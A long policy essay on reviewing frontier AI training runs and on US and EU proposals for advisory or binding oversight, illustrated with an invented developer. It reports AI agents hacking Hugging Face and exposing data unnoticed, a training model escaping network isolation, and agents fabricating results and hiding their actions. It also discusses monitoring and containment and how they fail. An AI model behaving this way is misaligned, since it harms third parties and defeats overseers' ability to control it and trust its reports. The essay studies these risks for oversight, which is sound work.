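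The rules exclude work assistants, customer service and scientific research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, and Latham & Watkins thinks internal use is probably excluded too. A coding assistant with 200 million users would be exempt, although other Chinese AI regulations might apply.

### Prior consultation on personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no user threshold, but it contains a procedure much like the review of Larkfield, the invented developer. Under Article 35, an organisation must write an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The article lists large-scale processing of sensitive data as one such case. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation has not managed to reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the national data protection authority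 before it begins processing.

The organisation sends the authority its impact assessment, the purposes and means of the processing, and the safeguards it plans. The authority has up to eight weeks to reply. It can take six more weeks if the case is complex, provided it tells the organisation within a month of receiving the request. It can also pause these periods while it waits for information. If the authority thinks the plan would break the GDPR, it must give written advice. It may also use its ordinary powers, including banning the processing temporarily or permanently.

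Consultation is therefore mandatory once the trigger applies, and an organisation that fails to consult can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority's advice isn't binding by itself, but the authority can forbid the project. According to the GDPR's preamble, it may still intervene later if it lets the deadline for responding pass. For some work in the public interest, national law may go further and impose licensing by requiring the authority's prior authorisation.

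Reliable EU-wide figures on how often organisations use Article 36 are hard to find, so we can't say how well the procedure works in practice. It probably leads to few consultations, because the organisation itself judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk, and it need not consult anyone if it decides they have. A company that wants to avoid eight weeks of delay and a possible ban has a strong reason to decide that. Numerical thresholds are less vulnerable to this problem. OpenAI could have disputed how to count its search users, but it could not very plausibly have claimed to have fewer than 45 million.

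### Two models under two triggers

Suppose a law applied the DSA's figure of 45 million monthly users to every AI product. One invented example is a companion app built on a small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. Another invented example is a model that Larkfield keeps for its own staff, with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. It writes most of the company's code and can find security flaws that human experts miss.

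| | Companion app | Larkfield's internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in the EU | 60 million | 3,000 |
| Above 45 million users? | Yes | No |
| Training compute | 9.6 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP? | No | Yes |

Under the user-count trigger, the companion app goes to reviewers, but a model trained with more than a thousand times as much compute does not. A compute trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the model but not the app. A law would cover both systems if meeting either threshold were enough, and neither if it required meeting both.

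Even if Larkfield later released its model to the public, the user trigger would be slow. Suppose the model gains 4 million monthly users in the EU every month. It passes 45 million in the twelfth month, but the six-month average that the DSA uses doesn't pass that number until the fourteenth. Larkfield might not have to publish a new figure for several months after that, and then the Commission would have to make its decision and allow four months for compliance. The review would probably come at least a year and a half after release, and even longer after Larkfield's staff began using the model.

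Even an either-or rule can miss some deployments. Larkfield could use distillation to make a small model that is still good at finding security flaws, and sell it to 200 engineering firms. That model could fall below both thresholds.

Counting people may also be the wrong way to measure internal use. Larkfield's 3,000 employees could have 100,000 copies of the model running at once, many with permission to change the company's systems. The number of copies, or the computing power they use, would give reviewers a better idea of how much the company has handed over to the model. No law discussed here uses such a measure, and only the developer would have the figures.

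The two triggers also need different reviews. For the companion app, reviewers would want to know how it treats lonely teenagers and how it responds when someone mentions suicide, and they could study complaints and records of use. For the internal model, they would ask whether anyone could steal it and whether Larkfield would notice if the model did something its staff hadn't asked for. A law with both triggers would need two lists of questions and probably two sets of reviewers.

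## What can be reviewed before and during a training run?

Before a training run begins, reviewers can read the developer's plans, inspect its data and security, and test its earlier models, but the new model doesn't exist yet. Once the run is under way, they can test saved copies of the unfinished model. Their evidence improves as training goes on, but by then the developer has spent more money and has more reason to finish.

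### What the developer can submit

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to be open about how they do this, and to give trusted bodies such as their home governments the details they couldn't safely publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight things a company could share before a frontier run and discusses who should see each.

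| Item | Use to reviewers | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers can keep staff free for the end of training | Depends |
| Expected training compute | Shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Depends |
| Training data | Biological sequences, for example, may point to dangerous biological skills | Depends |
| Expected capabilities and risks | Shows whether the company expects to approach a risk threshold | Depends |
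| Monitoring during the run | Shows whether the company would notice a surprise | The public, except for details that would help an attacker |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Shows who is responsible and helps rule out secret runs | Depends, but only the government if publication would raise the risk |
| Physical, staff and computer security | Shows how hard it would be to steal the model or sabotage the run | The government gets the details; the public learns only whether security is sufficient |
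| Testers, their resources and their time | Shows whether anyone independent can test the model properly | The public |

"Depends" marks the items where Belfield sees a large public benefit from publication but also a commercial cost, and doesn't settle which is greater.

The monitoring plan should also include conditions for stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares developers' own policies, found conditions for halting development if safeguards prove insufficient. Reviewers would want conditions they can check. Larkfield, the invented developer, could promise to pause if a partly trained model completes more than 3 of 20 simulated break-ins. If it instead promised to pause when the risk became "unacceptable", it could decide what that meant in the middle of an expensive run.

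Belfield points out that reviewers can check several of the items against each other. Suppose Larkfield declares a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of top speed. The cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the run should take about 69 days. If the file gives an end date 140 days after the start, Larkfield has either planned for long interruptions or understated its compute by half. Reviewers can spot this mismatch before training starts, without access to the model.

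### Forecasting from smaller runs

The expected capabilities are the hardest part of the file to check. To forecast them, a developer trains several small models with similar methods, measures how well each predicts text, and extends the trend to the planned run. Suppose Larkfield's small models have these average prediction errors:

- 2.00 at 10²² FLOP
- 1.90 at 10²³ FLOP
- 1.82 at 10²⁴ FLOP

The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the error by 0.10 and the next by 0.08, which is four-fifths as much. If the pattern continues, two more tenfold increases will lower it by about 0.064 and 0.051, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will end with an error of about 1.70.

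Researchers often convert this error into perplexity by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the error. Here the result is about 5.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.5 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI favours basing those thresholds on perplexity combined with other tests.

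But perplexity is an average, and a dangerous ability may hardly affect it. Suppose one token in a million in the test text concerns how to attack computer networks, and the model's error on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. That is a large improvement in one skill, but the average error would fall by only 0.000004, which is too little for any reviewer to notice in a forecast.

A steady improvement in the average can also produce a sudden jump in what the model can do. For example, if an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the attack less than once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. This may partly explain jumps like the one OpenAI saw in arithmetic while developing GPT-3.

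A developer can also test its small models on the dangerous task itself. If they sometimes succeed, the developer can extrapolate the trend in their scores to the large model. If they all score zero, the developer can't tell from those scores whether the large model will also score zero or be very good at the task.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Reviewers could partly solve this by choosing the test text themselves and watching the company run the test.

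Belfield also accepts that perfect prediction is impossible, so he wants companies to look for surprises during training. A forecast still helps reviewers choose which tests to prepare. If the model turns out to be much better than forecast, reviewers should doubt the rest of the file, since the company probably chose its safeguards for a weaker model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked through several other systems and then broke into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which took the figure from the independent review by METR and Redwood Research. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports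 that the whole episode lasted two months, that nobody realised what the agents were doing during that time, and that they exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet.

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. A review that begins only when a company prepares to release a model would not have examined this prototype.

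It is less clear that a review before training would have prevented the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill at the time, and a training plan might have contained little about how OpenAI would run such tests. But reviewers could have asked which activities the company monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. A reviewer with a full list of those runs might well have noticed the gap.

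In a later incident, on 20 September, a research model still in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. There is no public sign that this model did comparable damage, but the incident shows that training can carry risks for outsiders before anyone has decided to deploy the model.

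### Testing the unfinished model

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. Reviewers can test it for dangerous skills, such as hacking, and for signs that it cheats to get a higher reward. They can also test whether it can detect when it is being tested. If it can, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Reviewers can also check whether people can still monitor the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that intends to cheat is easier to catch if it writes that down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests of how well models can be monitored, both during training and before deployment. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a good result early in the run may not hold later.

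An early checkpoint can look safer than it is. A language model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text but may be bad at following instructions, so it may fail a hacking test that it could pass after a little more training. Reviewers should ask the developer to fine-tune a copy for the test, or treat a low score as weak evidence that the model is safe.

Training can continue while reviewers test a checkpoint. Suppose reviewers test Larkfield's model three times during its 69-day run and take a week each time. If Larkfield pauses training to wait for each result, the run takes 21 days (about 30%) longer. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the run costs about $84 million, so each week's pause would waste about $8.5 million of computing time unless Larkfield used the chips for something else. If training continues, Larkfield loses no time, but the model will have had about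 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training when the results arrive, as much as a whole run just above the European threshold. A reasonable compromise would be to continue training by default and pause only if the first day or two of testing finds something alarming.

Real pauses have lasted longer than that. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, though it said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Monitoring also takes computation, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the amount being monitored.

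A high score on a single test usually justifies more testing, since the test may be faulty. Advice to pause makes sense if continuing could cause serious harm before anyone has time to fix the problem. Reviewers might find, for example, that:

- the model can already break out of the environment in which it trains
- the model has a dangerous skill that the company's security plan assumed it would lack
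- the monitoring system misses bad behaviour that reviewers planted to test it

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards before it deploys models with "High" capability in areas such as cybersecurity. For "Critical" capability, which could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm, the company must also have safeguards during development. When OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capability, it extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until they met the company's new security requirements.

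The next opportunity for review comes before the company's own staff start using the model. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. At the internal stage, employees can connect the model to the internet, their messages and the company's code. Reviewers should test the model with the permissions staff will give it, and check whether it tries to get around restrictions or send data to the wrong place. They often won't need to advise against internal use altogether, because the company can withhold the riskiest permissions while it fixes a problem.

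METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done. We can't tell how common such incidents are without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. Current rules only partly cover internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal use.

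### Safety cases for training

A file of plans and test results still needs an argument that connects them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases, like the one in Larkfield's file, for decisions about training as well as deployment. Other industries already use safety cases, including nuclear power, which Belfield gives as an example. In a safety case for a training run, the developer might argue that the model won't be able to cause serious harm, that it couldn't escape its test environment if it tried, or that staff would stop it in time.

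On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases for training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

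The case has to cover three subjects:

1. Alignment training, meaning how the company trains the model to behave as intended. People and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the company should track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which the run can't proceed.
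2. Containment, meaning how the company keeps the model inside its training environment. Staff attack that environment with checkpoints from frontier runs to find weaknesses, and keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
3. Monitoring, meaning how the company notices bad behaviour during the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

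The assessment takes place mostly inside the company. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a head or vice president of research, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is sound. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately begin its plan for pausing all affected runs.

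This is stricter than advisory review in one respect, because a single senior leader can stop the run. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which also wrote the rules and can change them. An outside reviewer could add a judgement that doesn't depend on the company's success. That reviewer would do well to start with the dissent report, since its author knows the system well and has already looked for the weak points.

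Reviewers could also use a developer's response times to calculate how long a dangerous agent could keep working. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after detection. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this doesn't shorten the time before the order is given. Reviewers should ask how much damage hundreds of agents could do in that hour.

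The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which starts from a model that already exists. Reviewers can test that model before the run, which makes reinforcement learning easier to review than pre-training. Cases for pre-training would have to rely much more on forecasts and results from earlier models. There is also some doubt about how well AI developers write such cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the AI work with long practice in safety-critical industries and calls for a rethink of its foundations.

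### Objections and replies

Companies object that the file would reveal commercial secrets. A rival that knew when a run would end could bring forward its own launch, and a description of the data might help copyright holders sue. Belfield replies that companies can give sensitive items to the government alone, and he thinks this shouldn't raise competition-law problems as long as competitors don't get those items privately. This answers most of the worry about rivals, but it doesn't help a company that fears the government, for instance because officials might use the file in an investigation.

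Leaks are a more serious concern, because a file describing a company's defences would be valuable to anyone trying to steal its model. Belfield would publish only a statement that security is sufficient, and he thinks it will be increasingly obvious where frontier training happens anyway, since the power supply of a very large cluster is often visible from satellites. He is right about the location, but a leak could still reveal the security plan. Reviewers could read the plan at the company's offices without taking a copy. This would slow them down a little, but it would avoid putting several companies' plans in one government database.

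Belfield replies to the concern about delay that companies already have all the information they would submit, so the paperwork would cost little compared with the run. This doesn't address the time spent waiting for an answer. Reviewers can shorten the wait by starting from provisional plans and testing checkpoints while training continues. A company also loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. InfoCom reports OpenAI's complaint that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, without its knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. A national rule would solve this problem among domestic companies, but not with foreign ones.

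Another objection is that outsiders don't know enough to judge a frontier training run. Even specialists struggle. METR used AI models to help analyse the Hugging Face incident, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said this analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Early notice gives reviewers time to hire people and prepare tests. METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study the training data. Reviewers can also stick to questions they can answer, such as whether the monitoring system catches planted bad behaviour, even if they may not be able to say whether a new training method is safe.

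Finally, plans change during a run. A developer may add data, extend training or give the model new tools, and the advice it received may then no longer apply. The solution is to tie the advice to stated conditions and require the developer to send an update when one of them changes. Larkfield might have to notify reviewers if its planned compute grows by more than a quarter, or before it gives the model access to the internet. It wouldn't have to report every small adjustment, and reviewers would recheck only the parts of the file that a reported change affects.

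## Which AI proposals and laws use advisory review, and which reject it?

Since 2023, governments, companies and advocacy groups have proposed very different rules for what happens after reviewers report on a training plan or a partly trained model. Hardly any of them want a review that developers must undergo and may then ignore. Early American designs were mostly meant to gather information, and most of the later ones let an official stop a model, at least in an emergency.

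### From registration to licensing

In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly for a national registry of large AI models. Developers would have to register models above a set size and give the government confidential information about them. The proposal doesn't require a review, since officials wouldn't have to recommend anything. But a government that requires registration can later attach conditions to it.

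Anderljung and colleagues, writing in the same month, treated registration as one of three parts of a regulatory system, along with safety standards and a way to enforce them, such as licensing or penalties from a supervisory authority. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models at the time, but its 2026 plan rejects licensing.

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required a company training a model above the compute threshold to tell the Commerce Department about the run, how it protected the model's parameters and the results of its safety tests. The order gave the department no power to stop a run over bad test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

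In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that would have required developers to notify a federal oversight body before training a frontier model and to get a licence before deploying it. The stricter requirement comes at deployment, when reviewers can know more about the model. But a model used internally could do harm before its developer applies for a licence. The U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024) followed in December, sponsored by the same four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

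### Advice to a regulator in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before training or releasing the model.

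The advice comes from a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that the Commission ought to designate it, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. The panel's view is therefore advisory, but it goes to a regulator rather than to the developer.

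Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to act on such an alert. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also talk to the developer first and make any promise to fix the problem legally binding. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

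Larkfield could therefore dispute the panel's findings, but it couldn't refuse the Commission's demands and carry on. The European system's main weakness is that the Commission may well act only after launch. A recall achieves little if people have already copied the model's published parameters.

### OpenAI's mandatory review without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which the company published on 2 June, is the clearest proposal for a review that developers must undergo but needn't obey. The reviewer would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests models by agreement with developers. The process would work as follows:

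1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it money, staff and access to classified computers. The duty to submit begins only when CAISI has enough expertise and capacity.
2. The developer of one of the most capable models submits it before public release. CAISI tests what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.
3. CAISI recommends ways to reduce the risks. It can't approve or block the release.
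4. The developer decides what to do, and publishes CAISI's findings and its own response.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set in law, the developer may release the model without penalty.

This closely resembles Larkfield's review, but it covers public releases instead of training runs. OpenAI would handle internal models separately, with private organisations certified by CAISI assessing them periodically. They would examine security, internal monitoring and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The assessors would report to CAISI, which would use the results to inform policymakers.

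Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote a line-by-line commentary on OpenAI's plan under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) argues that a "mandatory" evaluation without a power to withhold permission is closer to advice. She thinks public disclosure, together with liability for severe harm, is workable for most of the plan but isn't enough for catastrophes, because a lawsuit afterwards can't undo one.

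She also objects to the deadline, which would help developers most when CAISI is busiest. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes six weeks, and the legal deadline is eight weeks. If three developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish the first two after six weeks and have two weeks left for the third. The third developer can then release its model when only a third of the evaluation is complete. A developer that expected a bad report could deliberately submit in a busy month. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI runs late, which would remove most of this incentive but make launch dates less certain.

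OpenAI also proposes that CAISI work with developers on methods for measuring self-improvement. Khan worries that companies would then shape the definition of danger even if CAISI formally wrote it. This is a particular problem for an advisory review, which pressures developers mainly through its published findings, because a test that rarely finds anything wrong creates little pressure.

OpenAI would use government purchasing to put some pressure on developers. Federal agencies couldn't use a frontier system on their own computers unless it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The proposal doesn't mention passing the evaluation, so this rule would mostly penalise developers that avoid review. In return for the new duties, OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws years before CAISI is ready to carry out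 the evaluations.

OpenAI's position may be shifting again. Altman and Brockman's later proposal for capability thresholds seems to require someone with the authority to judge a company's safeguards inadequate.

### Standards and emergency stops

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, wants the government to have the final say on whether a company's safety framework is good enough. Under ARI's proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a regulator would set minimum safety standards, and government examiners would test models and inspect companies for compliance. The plan covers internal use as well as public release. ARI borrows part of it from banking, where the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams of supervisors for the largest banks. Private verifiers might later share the work, but the government would always make the final decision.

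ARI and OpenAI disagree most sharply about what should happen when a regulator and a developer dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. ARI would stop further development or deployment until they settle the matter, while OpenAI would let the developer proceed and publish its reasons.

ARI also proposes an emergency power for dangers that the standards don't cover. Senior officials could order a developer to stop training, internal use or release. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court took too long. To get the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

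The original FRONTIER Act falls between the two plans. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of their June draft of a longer Great American AI Act, which included a voluntary federal testing programme. The draft also required private verification of the most powerful models. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

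The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also need an assessment from an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The verifier judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

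Verifiers recommend corrections, and the drafters expected some developers not to make them. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be too risky, unless it shows that it found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to record every problem they notice. It may also lead them to recommend far more than necessary, and developers may then take the important recommendations less seriously.

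The bill's veto is for emergencies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act earlier, when a verifier first finds a gap. Suppose a verifier tells Larkfield that a skilled thief could copy its best model, and Larkfield does nothing. If no theft seems imminent, officials may have no ground for an emergency order, and the review would then work much like advice.

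### The bills of late 2026

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The original bill would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the revised bill would let states keep stricter laws, according to a summary Trahan issued on 19 November. She had not published the bill text a week later.

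In the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised bill with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act is a bill from Senator Adam Schiff. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

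The SAFE draft is reportedly the strictest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of that work, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, long enough for a developer to train and release several generations of models.

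The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, with private verifiers doing the assessments. Schiff introduced the bill three months after his September article, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), which praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate risks and report them. Such monitors could be purely advisory, so his views seem to have hardened over the autumn.

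Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. That is broadly true of the July text too, although it would require officials to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and for the verifiers' assessments, and companies would have to follow the frameworks they publish. But each developer would choose its own risk thresholds within its framework, so two companies could both comply while tolerating quite different risks.

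An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a new Department of Energy testing programme. As introduced, it would let a developer that cooperated deploy its model even after a bad result. Developers would have to hand over material such as code, training data and model parameters when the department asked. A developer that refused couldn't deploy its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would use what it learned to draft a permanent system for Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

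The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the government a veto but no review beforehand. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and be able to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

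None of these federal bills had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview of American AI law. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it hasn't passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November, which probably helps the stricter bills. President Trump could still veto them, and in September he dismissed calls for regulation.

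States may act sooner. Annual audits in Illinois begin in 2028, and an adverse finding will mean a possible breach of the law, which is more serious than declining advice. California is considering a much stronger system. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. Under these, the state would set safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Hadfield, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal, was among the experts who advised on the recommendations.

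### Why advise, and why block?

Supporters of advisory review can point to the poor state of the tests. Khan observes that researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. An official who blocks a model on these grounds may be guessing. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise, and it doesn't want a single institution to act as gatekeeper. It also wants developers to be able to release models in stages and learn from each release, which is hard if every version needs permission.

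Supporters of a veto reply that a developer shouldn't judge its own safety. In September 2026, a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent audits in a letter published by ARI (2026). The coalition argued that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes. It didn't trust developers to set the rules after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer.

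Liability may not close the gap. For example, suppose Larkfield is worth $100 billion and a two-month delay would cost it $300 million. Reviewers estimate that releasing now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and that the delay would remove this risk.

- The expected damage to society is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion, so the delay is worth its cost.
- Larkfield can lose at most everything it owns, so its own expected loss is 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million. It saves money by ignoring the advice.

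Larkfield's managers might still wait, out of conscience or concern for the company's reputation, but they have a financial reason not to. Insurance could narrow the gap if the law required enough of it, though few insurers could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

With the same numbers, a veto would be a mistake if the true chance of the damage were 1 in 10,000. The expected damage would then be $100 million, and a regulator that insisted on the delay would waste $200 million. Nobody can currently estimate such chances to within a factor of ten. The case for a veto is therefore much stronger when the possible harm is enormous and irreversible than when a developer can correct its mistake after release.

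Companies fear that either advisory or binding review could expose their secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, criticized the audits in the June draft because they could expose trade secrets. Advisory reviewers need the same files as a regulator with a veto. If they also publish their findings, as OpenAI proposes, an advisory review might reveal more than a confidential licence application.

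Developers disagree about whether review should be binding. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic went much further and proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with the government able to block or reverse deployments that failed. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. It's hard to say which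 of these positions reflects what Anthropic would accept in practice.

### Prior approval and free speech

In the United States, a veto also raises a free speech problem. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone speaks or publishes. If releasing a model counts as speech, a company could challenge a licensing law on this ground. Advisory review is legally safer because the developer doesn't need permission.

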